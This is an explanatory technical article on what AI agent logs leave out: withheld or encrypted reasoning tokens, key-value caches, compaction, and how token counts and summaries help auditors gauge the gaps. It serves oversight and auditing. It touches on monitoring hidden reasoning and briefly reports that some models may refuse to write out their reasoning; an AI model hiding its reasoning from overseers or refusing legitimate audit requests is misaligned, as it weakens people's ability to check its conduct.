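# What an AI Agent's Log Leaves Out: Hidden Reasoning, Cached Activations and Latent State

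## What an agent's state is and what a log records

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop until it finishes a task, with tools for reading files, executing commands or searching the web. Operators usually keep a log of each run. A typical message log holds the instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results as readable text. Engineers read it to find out why a run failed, and auditors read it to judge whether the agent behaved as it should have.

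An agent's log often contains only part of what the agent's next step depended on. Many models write long stretches of reasoning that their providers withhold. All models compute large arrays of internal numbers, which the software normally discards, and a few designs carry information forward in numbers that never become text. Anyone with the right files can recover some of this material, but some of it is permanently lost.

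### The model and the loop around it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software represents each token as a whole number, its position in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model is a set of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward.

To continue a text, the software performs a forward pass. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the sequence and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them with its own weights to produce new vectors, and these intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The software uses the top layer's vector for the last token to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the end of the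 sequence, and repeats the procedure. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

A model on its own only continues text. A surrounding program, called a harness, turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. The harness combines the instructions, tool definitions and user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command to run. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn. Codex sends the entire history with every request, so the server doesn't need to store the conversation between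 requests. The length of this history is limited by the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one call can handle.

Recent models also generate reasoning tokens, which are text a model writes for itself before or between its visible outputs. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* illustrates this with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model emits a special marker that opens an analysis channel, then plain text, then markers that open the channel for the final answer. A parser separates the two channels, but the reasoning is part of the same token sequence as everything else and affects later tokens in the same way. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that developers using the company's commercial models do not see these tokens, although the tokens take up room in the context window and developers pay for them. In the guide's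 sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (86%) are reasoning tokens.

### One run and its log

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing login test. The prompt contains 12,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and pasted source code. The agent generates 8,000 reasoning tokens in several stretches and 700 visible tokens of messages and tool calls. Its tools return 2,300 tokens of file contents and test output. The provider withholds the reasoning, and the developer stores everything else.

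| Part of the invented run | Tokens | Tokens in the readable log |
|---|---|---|
| Input (instructions, tool definitions, request) | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Reasoning | 8,000 | 0 |
| Visible output (messages, tool calls) | 700 | 700 |
| Tool results | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Total | 23,000 | 15,000 |

The log holds 65% of the tokens, but most of these are input and tool results, which came from outside the model. The model generated 8,700 tokens, and the log has only 700 of them, so 92% are missing. The 92% figure matters more to anyone who wants to know why the agent edited one file and left another alone.

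Real logs can hold less than this one. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its fields for generative AI include tool names and the numbers of input, output, cached and reasoning tokens, so a log can show that 8,000 reasoning tokens existed without containing any of them. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the event that captures the chat history is opt-in, so an operator who never turns it on may have the token counts but not the conversation. A log can also lack part of the input. In its prompt caching documentation, OpenAI lists a hidden system message with the company's own instructions before anything the developer writes. With such a model, the 12,000 tokens in the invented log would be slightly less than the whole input.

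### The key-value cache

A message log leaves out numerical data as well as withheld text. To see whether the missing numerical data matters, we have to follow a token through a layer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, or close relatives of them. In each layer of a transformer, an operation named attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions. For the token at position $j$, the layer multiplies the incoming vector $h_j$ by three weight matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value:

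$$q_j = W_Q h_j, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

Roughly, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes them, the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for what it has to offer, and the value for the content it contributes. The layer compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at every position up to $t$, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

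$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad a_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Suppose the agent in the invented run is about to put a file name into an edit command. The query at that position may match the keys of tokens in an earlier error message, and the values at those tokens then contribute to the vector the model uses to predict the name.

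The layer multiplies $a_t$ by a further matrix and adds the result to $h_t$. A small network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds its output too. The sum enters the next layer. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the complete equations, in which several attention "heads" work in parallel, the layer rescales vectors before using them, and a rotation encodes each token's position in its query and key. These refinements use only the incoming vectors, the positions and fixed weights, so they don't change the flow of information.

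The model uses a token's query once but reuses its key and value when processing every later token. The software therefore stores every past token's keys and values, at every layer, in the key-value cache. It fills the cache in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decoding, it processes one new token at a time, adds that token's key and value to the cache at each layer, and compares its query with the stored keys. If the cache survives between calls, the invented run consists of one prefill over 12,000 input tokens, 8,700 decoding steps, and a short prefill each time a tool result arrives.

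The cache is much larger than the tokens it is computed from. Qasim and colleagues report that it takes 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3-4B, a small model with 34 layers. The 23,000 tokens of the invented run would therefore need a cache of about 3.2 gigabytes, while their token IDs, at four bytes each, would fit in 92 kilobytes. Providers keep caches for a while so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse the work, and after that they have good reason to delete them. OpenAI offers minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes and 12 hours on recent models.

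### What makes a record sufficient

Losing the cache matters if it held information that the tokens did not. The statistical concept of a sufficient statistic makes this question precise. A summary of some data is a sufficient statistic for a prediction if, once the summary is known, the rest of the data would not improve the prediction.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, applied this idea to processes that unfold over time. They divided a process into a past and a future, and grouped two pasts together exactly when both lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. Each group is a causal state. They proved that the causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does, and that it keeps the least information about the past of any summary that predicts equally well.

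The Even Process, a toy example in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014), shows that a long record can fail to determine a state that has only two possible values. The process emits zeros and ones, and the ones come only in blocks of even length. After an even number of ones, the next symbol is equally likely to be a zero or a one. After an odd number, it must be a one. Two states, even and odd, are therefore enough to predict the process as well as possible. An observer who has recorded only the last ten symbols can identify the current state if at least one of them is a zero, but not if all ten are ones. A longer fixed window can fail in the same way, because a block of ones can be longer than any fixed window.

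An agent also receives inputs, such as tool results and new user messages, and its state has no need to predict those. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the theory to cover this case: two pasts share a state if they lead to the same probabilities for future outputs under the same future inputs. This yields the definition that suits agents. Let $H$ be the whole history of a run, with everything the model has read, generated and computed so far, let $X$ be the future inputs, $Y$ the future outputs, and $\theta$ the weights and settings. Then $S$ is sufficient if

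$$P(Y \mid S, X, \theta) = P(Y \mid H, X, \theta)$$

An agent's effective state is information $S$ that meets this condition. (Shalizi and Crutchfield use "effective state" more loosely, for any grouping of pasts, whether it predicts well or badly.) A log is sufficient if someone who has the log, the weights and the settings can recover the effective state. A sufficient log may also contain information that isn't needed to recover the state.

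An agent's future inputs depend on its own outputs. For example, a tool result reveals which tool call came before it. We should therefore read the equation one step at a time, to mean that for any continuation of the run, $S$ plus that continuation gives the same next-token probabilities as $H$ plus that continuation. Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume a stationary process, whose statistics do not change over time, with an infinitely long past. An agent's run has a beginning, and its statistics change as it goes on. The definition of sufficiency still applies, but the proofs that causal states are minimal and unique do not automatically carry over.

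The developer's files reach the model only through tool results, which count as inputs, so the files are not part of the effective state in this sense.

### Why the tokens determine the cache

Standard language models use causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at position $t$ therefore depends only on the first $t$ tokens, as one can verify layer by layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from this property.

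Each token's vector entering the first layer comes from a lookup table that is part of the weights, so the token determines it. Suppose the tokens determine all the vectors entering a given layer. The queries, keys and values are products of those vectors with fixed matrices, and position enters only as a fixed rotation, so the tokens determine them too. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, which together with the values determine the average $a_t$, and the small network at the end of the layer applies a fixed function to its input. The tokens therefore determine the vectors that leave this layer and enter the next. By induction, this is true of every layer, so the tokens determine every key and value in the cache.

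Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, states the result as a lemma. If $KV_i$ denotes all the keys and values at position $i$ and $t_1, \dots, t_i$ are the tokens up to that point, then

$$KV_i = F(t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

for a function $F$ that depends only on the model. The cache is one particular encoding of the tokens and adds no information to them. The lemma presupposes a forward pass with no random elements, which is normal once training is over, and it ignores the small numerical differences that can arise between two runs of the same computation.

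Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion weights. They generated 30 tokens by greedy decoding, once with the cache and once recomputing everything at each step, and the outputs matched token for token on all six. The models were small and the outputs short, but the claim follows from the architecture, and the experiment mainly confirms that it holds in working software. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers are sliding-window layers, which attend only to a recent stretch of text. They found that rebuilding a key in such a layer also requires the token's position within the window, but the sequence length and window size determine that position, so the claim still holds.

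The same reasoning applies to the agent's future. The top vector at the last position gives the probabilities for the next token. The software draws a token and adds it to the sequence, which then determines the probabilities for the following token. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of any continuation, with tool results added as they arrive. All the tokens of a run, together with the weights and settings, are therefore enough to determine these probabilities. The settings must include the temperature and the harness's rules for what to keep in the context. Past random draws don't need a separate record because their outcomes are the tokens.

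Activations also determine the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost all possible weights, two different prompts never produce the same final vector, and reports no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. It also gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the vectors at one layer. The algorithm tries candidate tokens at the first position until the computed vector matches the stored one, then moves to the next position. Anyone with the weights can therefore recover an agent's text, including withheld reasoning, from its saved activations.

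None of this makes the visible messages sufficient by themselves. The log of the invented run lacks 8,000 tokens from inside the sequence, and many different stretches of reasoning could have stood there and led to the same visible text. Perhaps the agent had concluded that login sessions expire too early. Perhaps it suspected the clock that the test uses. In either case its visible message might announce another run of the test, and the edit that followed would be a different one. Let $V$ be the visible text and $R$ the hidden reasoning. Someone who knows only $V$ has to average over the possibilities (leaving $X$ and $\theta$ out of the notation):

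$$P(Y \mid V) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid V)\, P(Y \mid V, R)$$

An average of several probability distributions is at least as uncertain as its components are on average. Shalizi and Crutchfield use this fact to show that grouping pasts with different futures in a summary makes it predict worse than the causal states do. Leaving out $R$ loses no predictive information only if every $R$ that could have accompanied $V$ leads to the same probabilities. This can happen, for example, when the task leaves one sensible next step whatever the agent had been considering. One hidden sentence about which file to blame could change what comes next, even if thousands of hidden tokens of repeated checking would not.

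Whether a log needs to include reasoning also depends on which turn one is studying. OpenAI describes a conversation in which the service discards reasoning tokens from earlier steps and carries over the visible ones, but it advises developers to pass the reasoning back during a series of tool calls. Once reasoning has left the context, it can affect the agent only through the text and changes it left behind. A log without that reasoning may therefore be enough to predict the next turn but a poor basis for explaining the turn that just ended.

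### Three kinds of gap

Different gaps in a log have to be filled in different ways. Some of the missing material is text that the log's keeper never received or never stored, which in the invented run means the 8,000 reasoning tokens and any hidden system message. Rerunning the model on the visible text will not reliably reproduce the reasoning, because the model sampled each token at random and would probably sample different ones the second time. To fill this gap, whoever holds the missing text has to disclose it.

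Other missing material was not saved but can be recomputed. This includes a standard transformer's activations and key-value cache, since a forward pass over the full token sequence produces them again. Outsiders can do this with an open-weight model, but only those who hold the weights can do it with a commercial one. Withheld text limits what can be recomputed, because every key and value after the first missing token, except in the lowest layer, depends on that token. If the agent in the invented run began to reason right after its 12,000 input tokens, the cache for those tokens can be recomputed from the log. The log also contains the 3,000 tokens of visible output and tool results that came later, but it is not enough to determine the model's state as it processed them.

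Finally, the recorded text does not determine some values, even for someone who has the weights. This can happen in the system from *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, a memento, after each one. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and a memento 194. Once a memento is complete, the software deletes the block's entries from the cache, and the model continues with the mementos and the current block. The memento's own keys and values stay in the cache. The model computed them while the block was still there, so they contain information about the block that the memento's wording lacks.

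To measure how much this matters, Kontonis and colleagues recomputed the mementos' cache entries without the blocks. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, fell by 15 percentage points. In a separate test, they recovered information about a deleted block from the memento's cache entries, even when the memento's text did not contain it. Two runs with identical surviving text can therefore be in different states.

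This is compatible with the layer-by-layer argument, because the deleted blocks were once tokens. A log that kept those tokens and recorded when the software removed them would still determine every value in the cache, but a log of only the surviving text would not. Reasoning that a model does in vectors, without turning it into words, can leave a similar gap in the log if it involves unrecorded random draws or starts from values from outside the run. If it is a fixed computation on recorded tokens, the vectors can still be recomputed, even if no one can interpret them.

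## Finding what the provider has withheld

An inventory of a log should start from the raw requests and responses between the harness and the provider, because log viewers can hide encrypted fields and empty blocks. It should record whether each item's text is readable, present only in encrypted form, or absent.

### Instructions, tool definitions and messages

A request usually opens with the developer's instructions, which are readable if the harness stored them. The provider may have put its own text before them, such as the hidden system message that OpenAI lists in its documentation. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to reasoning in its Claude models, says the server also writes some settings into the prompt, namely the thinking configuration and the effort level (how much work the model should put into a response). If the log records these settings, Anthropic can rebuild the tokens, but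 an outsider can't, because they don't know the wording.

Settings can also change during a run. OpenAI lets developers insert a `configuration_update` item that raises the reasoning effort from low to high. Later responses still report the original level in their `reasoning.effort` field, so a log built from response metadata alone would show low effort throughout.

Tool definitions are sent in a separate field from the messages, so a logger that saves only messages omits them. They can make up much of the input. Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, prints the token counts of an agent that handles customer-support tickets with seven tools. Its first call had 1,732 input tokens, although the only message was a request of about 160 words. The request would be a few hundred tokens, so the tool definitions probably account for most of the rest.

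Messages, tool calls and tool results are normally readable, but the log may contain text the model no longer had. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results or old reasoning on the server before the prompt reaches Claude. The developer's copy of the conversation can still contain the cleared text. Someone reading it might conclude that the agent ignored an error message, when the server had removed it several calls earlier.

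### Reasoning items

When a Claude model reasons before answering, the response contains a thinking block with two fields. The `thinking` field holds readable text or is empty. The `signature` field, despite its name, holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. No setting returns the original text, but the developer can request a summary. On Claude 5 and later models, and on some slightly older ones, the `thinking` field is empty by default.

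In one of Anthropic's sample requests, which resembles the invented run, a login test fails after an hour and the agent must find out why and fix it. After a tool result, the sample response contains two thinking blocks and then a call that edits `auth.py`. By default, both blocks are empty. A beta setting called `updates` leaves the first block empty and fills the second with a note for the person watching, which begins "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token". A third setting, `summarized`, fills both blocks with text without marking which is the note and which is the reasoning. The log could therefore include or omit an explanation of the edit, depending on a display setting that doesn't affect the edit.

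A separate model writes the summaries, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them. When the harness sends a thinking block back, the server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning into the prompt. The model likewise gets back its full notes between tool calls, although the developer sees only a shortened version. A summary in the log is therefore evidence about the agent's state, to the extent that it is accurate, but it is not part of that state.

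OpenAI's reasoning items have a similar structure. Developers have to request a summary, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization. OpenAI returns the full reasoning in an `encrypted_content` field when the developer uses stateless mode, in which OpenAI does not store the response. Otherwise OpenAI keeps the reasoning on its servers and the developer continues the conversation by sending an ID, so by default the log doesn't contain even an encrypted copy.

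A May 2026 version of Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 3, describes thought steps with a mandatory encrypted signature and an optional summary. Summaries are off by default and can be missing even when the developer turns them on, for instance because the request was too simple. In Google's older interface, signatures are attached to other parts of the response. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* warns that when a response arrives in pieces, the signature may come in a piece with no text. A logger that discards pieces without text would lose the only copy of the reasoning the developer receives.

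Anthropic's safety systems sometimes redact part of the reasoning. The response then contains a `redacted_thinking` block with encrypted data and no readable text, whatever the display setting. The cloud company AWS resells access to Claude, and its documentation page *Thinking encryption* describes these blocks as expected behavior and notes that the model can still use the redacted reasoning. Code that looks only for `thinking` blocks drops the redacted ones without warning.

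A thinking block may be missing because the model didn't think, rather than because the provider withheld the text. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model decides for each request whether to think, and that no effort level guarantees a thinking block. Calls that only process a tool result may not have one. Google includes the signature even when the model barely reasoned, so a signature is weak evidence that the provider withheld much reasoning.

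An operator who runs an open-weight model such as GPT-OSS receives every token it generates, with the reasoning in its own channel. If the log lacks that reasoning, the harness discarded it, and the operator can change the harness to keep it. Even a complete record of the reasoning does not show what was in the model's context at a given step, because the template that turns a conversation into tokens often leaves out reasoning from earlier turns. The operator therefore also needs the prompt as the model received it.

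| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini 3) | Open-weight model, run by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions, tools, messages | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Summary of the reasoning | Only on request on recent models | Only on request | Only on request, sometimes empty | Not needed |
| Full reasoning | Encrypted, in every thinking block | Encrypted in stateless mode, otherwise on OpenAI's servers | Encrypted, or handled by Google's servers | Readable |
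| Token count for the reasoning | Part of the output count | Part of the output count, also listed separately | Listed separately from the output count | Operator can count the tokens |

### Why the encrypted copy passes through the client

A provider that hides a model's reasoning from its customers may still send them an encrypted copy. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains why in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The provider's server holds the reasoning while it produces a response, but it does not always keep a session open between requests. In several modes of use, the client has to carry the whole transcript, including the hidden reasoning, from one request to the next. Encryption prevents the client from reading or altering that reasoning.

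Tool calls make this necessary even within a single turn. In the invented run, the agent reasons and then asks to run the login test. The test output reaches the model in a new request. If that request left out the reasoning that led to the test, the model would have to choose its next step without it. Google Cloud compares the signature to a "save state", and its service rejects a request to a Gemini 3 model if a required signature is missing.

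Some customers also have an agreement that the provider stores nothing after returning a response. For them, the encrypted copy in the client's files may be the only copy left.

If a log has all its encrypted blocks, the provider can decrypt them, rebuild the prompt and continue the run, so the log may be sufficient for the provider in the sense defined earlier. The same file is not sufficient for the developer who owns it, because the developer cannot decrypt the blocks.

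Encrypted blocks also affect anyone who shares logs. Anthropic's customer support article *Preserved thinking* notes that a block can contain private information that nobody will see by inspecting the transcript. A developer who deletes a password from a tool result may leave a copy of it in the encrypted reasoning that followed. Anthropic's technical guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, therefore tells developers who remove a secret to remove every later thinking block as well, which can leave the log with no reasoning after that point.

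### How providers came to hide reasoning

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. According to its announcement, the company wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it had not trained the model to make that text follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason.

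Other developers at first showed their models' reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did so with the open-weight model R1, released in January 2025, and Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following month. Anthropic moved to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025, as AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records. In its October 2025 documentation, Anthropic still invited customers who needed Claude 4's full output to contact its sales team. Summaries remained the default through Claude Opus 4.6, and later models return an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary.

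Anthropic's main stated reason today for withholding reasoning is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and argues that the resulting models can gain dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, without the original model's safeguards. OpenAI gives the same reason for some of its restrictions on reusing reasoning.

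Developers have objected to hidden reasoning since o1 appeared. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that hiding key details of how a model had evaluated a prompt was a step backwards for people who build software on it. Developers also pay for reasoning tokens they cannot read. Anthropic has said that the more detailed reasoning in the first few lines of its older models' summaries was particularly helpful for prompt engineering. Developers can't rely on asking the model to write out its reasoning in an ordinary message, because several recent Claude models may refuse.

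Providers have a serious reason to withhold a model's reasoning, since competitors could use it to train a rival model through distillation. But withholding it also keeps it from auditors and from operators who are investigating a failed run. Providers offer summaries as a compromise, which help auditors and operators only if someone switched them on before the run.

### When earlier reasoning reaches the model

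For each request, the server selects which encrypted blocks to decrypt and include, according to rules that differ between providers and models. Storing a block and sending it back therefore does not ensure that the model will use it.

How much earlier reasoning a model can use depends first on the model's age. Anthropic's newer models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns in context by default. A turn is everything from a user's message to the agent's final answer. Older Anthropic models, including the Haiku models through Haiku 4.5, keep only the current turn's reasoning, and the server strips the rest. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 also use only the current turn's reasoning by default, while the GPT-5.6 models receive any available reasoning from earlier turns as well. Developers can override OpenAI's default on supported models with the `reasoning.context` setting, and each response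 includes the mode that was used.

A change of model can also make reasoning unusable. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, so the server leaves them out if a developer switches from Fable to Opus mid-conversation. The reverse switch preserves the reasoning on Anthropic's own platform. OpenAI permits reuse within a model family if the new model is at least as capable as the old one. The model can also change without any action by the developer, as when a routing program chooses another model or a fallback model takes over after a refusal. None of the permitted fallback models can read the reasoning of the Claude model that refused.

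On recent models, both companies also check whether the developer has changed what came before a block. Anthropic ties each block to its prefix, which consists of the system instructions, tool definitions and all earlier messages. If any of these change, the request either fails or goes through without the affected blocks, depending on a setting. This check applies to every account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several others, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, so the same harness can work for one customer and fail for another. Anthropic concedes that such edits have legitimate uses, including shortening a long history, inserting reminders and changing tools partway through.

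OpenAI removes the reasoning item and lets the request proceed. A response field called `input_transformations` gives the reason:

| Reason | When OpenAI removes the reasoning item |
|---|---|
| `turn_boundary` | The item comes from an earlier turn, and the model uses only reasoning from the current one. |
| `prefix_mismatch` | The developer inserted or edited something before the item, for example by rewriting an old tool result (GPT-6.2 and later). |
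| `model_mismatch` | The request goes to a different model family, or to a less capable model in the same family. |
| `organization_mismatch` | The item comes from another organization, or from a different workspace under a different user. |
| `end_user_mismatch` | The identifier for the end user differs from the one on the original request (GPT-6.2 and later). |

When someone continues an old OpenAI run from its log, adding new items at the end is harmless. Deleting whole items does not by itself trigger `prefix_mismatch`, but rewriting one old tool result to remove a customer's name triggers it for every reasoning item that follows.

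These rules give identical logs a second way to belong to different states. We have already seen the first: the hidden reasoning itself may differ while the visible text is the same. Now let $V$ be the visible text, let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be the stretches of hidden reasoning so far, and let $k_i$ be 1 if the server includes $R_i$ in the next prompt and 0 if it does not. Apart from hidden instructions, the model works from

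$$C = V \text{ together with every } R_i \text{ for which } k_i = 1$$

The readable log contains only $V$. A log that also stores the encrypted blocks contains each $R_i$ in a form the provider can read, but it still lacks the $k_i$.

Encrypted reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 work only in the account that created them or one linked to it. Suppose two people have exact copies of a log containing these blocks, and each sends the same next message to the model with the same settings. In the original account, the server decrypts the earlier reasoning and the model continues from it. In an unrelated account, the server drops the blocks without an error. The stored messages remain identical because the server never changes the developer's copy. A logger that saves only the messages will miss the two differences in the second account's response, which lists the dropped blocks in `input_transformations`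 and has a lower input token count because Anthropic does not bill for them.

### Compaction and the missing middle

A long run eventually fills the context window. Compaction makes room by replacing older parts of the conversation with something shorter, which may be readable or encrypted.

OpenAI offers an encrypted form of compaction. The developer sets a threshold, which is 200,000 tokens in the company's sample code. When the context grows past it, the server compresses the conversation into a compaction item, removes older material from the context and continues the run. The item carries forward important state and reasoning in a form not meant for human readers. Developers can also request compaction through a separate endpoint. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, this endpoint returns all the user messages, followed by a single compaction item. Only the user's messages are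 readable in the new history, and whatever remains of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results is in the encrypted item.

To keep requests small, OpenAI suggests that developers who use automatic compaction drop everything before the latest compaction item. The agent can continue without that material, but many harnesses use one list both as the input for the next request and as the record of the run, so pruning the input also deletes those items from the record. If the invented run were pruned this way after its third tool result, the log would lose 2,300 tokens of file contents and test output, along with all the messages and tool calls up to that point. The agent's closing message would come directly after an encrypted item, and with automatic compaction even the developer's original request could be gone.

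Tools can disappear from view too. A developer may add a tool in the middle of a conversation, and automatic compaction saves its definition inside the encrypted item. After pruning, the agent can call a tool that nothing readable in the log defines. (When the developer triggers compaction explicitly, those definitions are not carried over, and the developer has to supply them again.)

A log that keeps the full original history shows everything that happened before the compaction. But the model works from the compaction item afterwards, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which details that item retained. Test output that is visible in the log, for example, may no longer influence the agent.

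Anthropic's compaction produces a readable summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary on the server, and it replaces older turns. Developers can keep the most recent turns word for word. The default instruction in a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Compaction* is to record anything that would help Claude continue, including the state of the task and the next steps. Developers can substitute their own instruction.

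Navid prints two of these summaries. In the run with five support tickets, the first compaction condensed 15 messages into one block, cutting the input from 5,661 tokens to 2,087. The block describes how the agent handled two tickets, which knowledge-base categories returned errors and what to do next. It leaves out the wording of the replies the agent drafted. A second compaction, two tickets later, also dropped a tracking number that the first had preserved. A reader who has only the current history can see exactly which details are missing and which text the agent continued from, but can see neither in OpenAI's encrypted item.

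Software between the provider and the log can blur this distinction. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting code editors to coding agents, has an optional field for a readable compaction summary. If an agent program leaves the field empty, the editor receives only a notice that compaction took place. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, can leave compaction to the provider, and UK AISI's *Compaction* describes the result as a provider-specific representation. A safety evaluation that uses this option with an OpenAI model can have an encrypted item in the middle of its records.

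### Measuring the gap with usage counts

Providers charge by the token, so they report how many tokens each call used. These counts are often the best available evidence about the size of what is missing. Suppose the agent in the invented run made four calls, and the server kept all its reasoning in context:

| Call | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Visible output tokens | Tokens in the tool result that followed |
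|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 16,150 | 2,500 | 150 | 800 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 1,500 | 200 | 500 |
| 4 | 21,800 | 1,000 | 200 | none |
| Total | (see below) | 8,000 | 700 | 2,300 |

If the provider lists reasoning tokens separately, adding them up gives the 8,000 missing tokens. If it reports only total output, subtracting the 700 visible tokens from the total of 8,700 gives the same figure. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning and not for the summary, so the visible count must exclude any summary text in the log.

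The companies also define their counts differently. OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in the output total, along with some formatting tokens that never appear in the text, so the subtraction is slightly inexact. In its "pro" mode, the total combines all the work that went into one answer. Google reports reasoning separately from output. The sample record in Google's guide has 62 input tokens, 171 output tokens and 297 thought tokens, for a total of 530. Using OpenAI's definition and subtracting the thought tokens from the output would give a negative number. When Navid's agent compacted its history, the main usage fields for the compaction call showed zero, and the real counts were in a separate list called `usage.iterations`.

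Adding up the input column counts the same tokens repeatedly, because each call sends the history again. The sum for the invented run is 69,550, about three times the number of distinct tokens. In Navid's run without compaction, the inputs of 17 calls add up to 109,269 tokens, though the last and longest had only 10,642.

The way the input grows from call to call is more useful. Let $I_n$ be the number of input tokens in call $n$, $V_n$ the visible output and $T_n$ the tool result. If nothing else changed, the reasoning that entered the context between two calls is

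$$K_n = I_{n+1} - I_n - V_n - T_n$$

For the first two calls this gives $16{,}150 - 12{,}000 - 150 - 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$, so all the reasoning from call 1 was still in the context for call 2. A result of zero would mean the server had left it out. A negative result means the server removed something that was previously in the context. For instance, if call 4 had reported only 14,800 input tokens, $K_3$ would be $-5{,}500$, and the model would have taken its last step with none of its earlier reasoning.

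In this example the counts are even enough to tell which blocks were present, because the three earlier stretches have 3,000, 2,500 and 1,500 tokens, and every combination of them has a different sum. An input of 17,800 tokens in call 4 would mean that only the first stretch had survived. Input counts can therefore be used to recover the $k_i$ missing from the stored messages, provided the service counts only what it shows the model. Anthropic states that it bills input tokens only for the thinking blocks shown to Claude. Real counts are less tidy than these, because formatting adds tokens and some providers list cached input separately.

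A reasoning count of zero indicates that the visible output of that call is all the text the model wrote, apart from formatting. If the call has no thinking block, it is because the model did not think, rather than because the log has a gap.

Any other count gives the amount of missing text but not its content. If a response can contain at most 128,000 reasoning tokens, one count carries at most 17 bits of information, and the four counts in the invented run carry at most 68. The missing text would hold 4,000 bits even if each reasoning token carried only half a bit that could not be predicted from the rest. The 3,000 tokens before the first tool call could be a careful plan, a suspicion about the test's clock that the agent later abandoned, or the same check repeated many times.

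## Judging how much a summary preserves

A token count shows how much reasoning is missing from a log. A summary is usually the only readable evidence of what that reasoning contained, and it exists only if the developer asked for one before the run. How far to trust the summary depends on what it leaves out and on whether the original reasoning was accurate.

### How summaries are made

Anthropic says that a separate model writes its summaries, that they preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, and that they can reach the developer piece by piece while the agent is still thinking. The summarizer therefore probably condenses the start of a long deliberation before the agent finishes it.

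As before, $R$ is the hidden reasoning, $V$ the visible text and $Y$ what the agent does next. Let $Z$ be the summary. The agent never receives $Z$, so once $R$ is known, $Z$ adds nothing to a prediction of $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid V, R, Z) = P(Y \mid V, R)$$

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(Y; Z \mid V) \le I(Y; R \mid V)$$

where $I(Y; Z \mid V)$ is the average number of bits that $Z$ contributes to predicting $Y$ for someone who already has $V$. A short summary can reach equality. If the only thing that mattered in 3,000 tokens was which file to edit, one sentence is enough. But the summarizer can't know which detail an investigator will need a month later.

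A summary's omissions are unlikely to be random. A summarizer that keeps the key ideas will tend to drop ideas the agent abandoned. Suppose the agent in the invented run spends 900 tokens suspecting the clock that the login test uses, then gives up on the idea and edits the session code. An accurate summary might mention only an expired token that the code never refreshes. If the clock turns out to be the real fault, the log won't show that the agent had considered it. A summary can also drop doubts, turning "this might be the cause, though it doesn't explain the second error" into "this is the cause". No one seems to have published a count of how often either happens.

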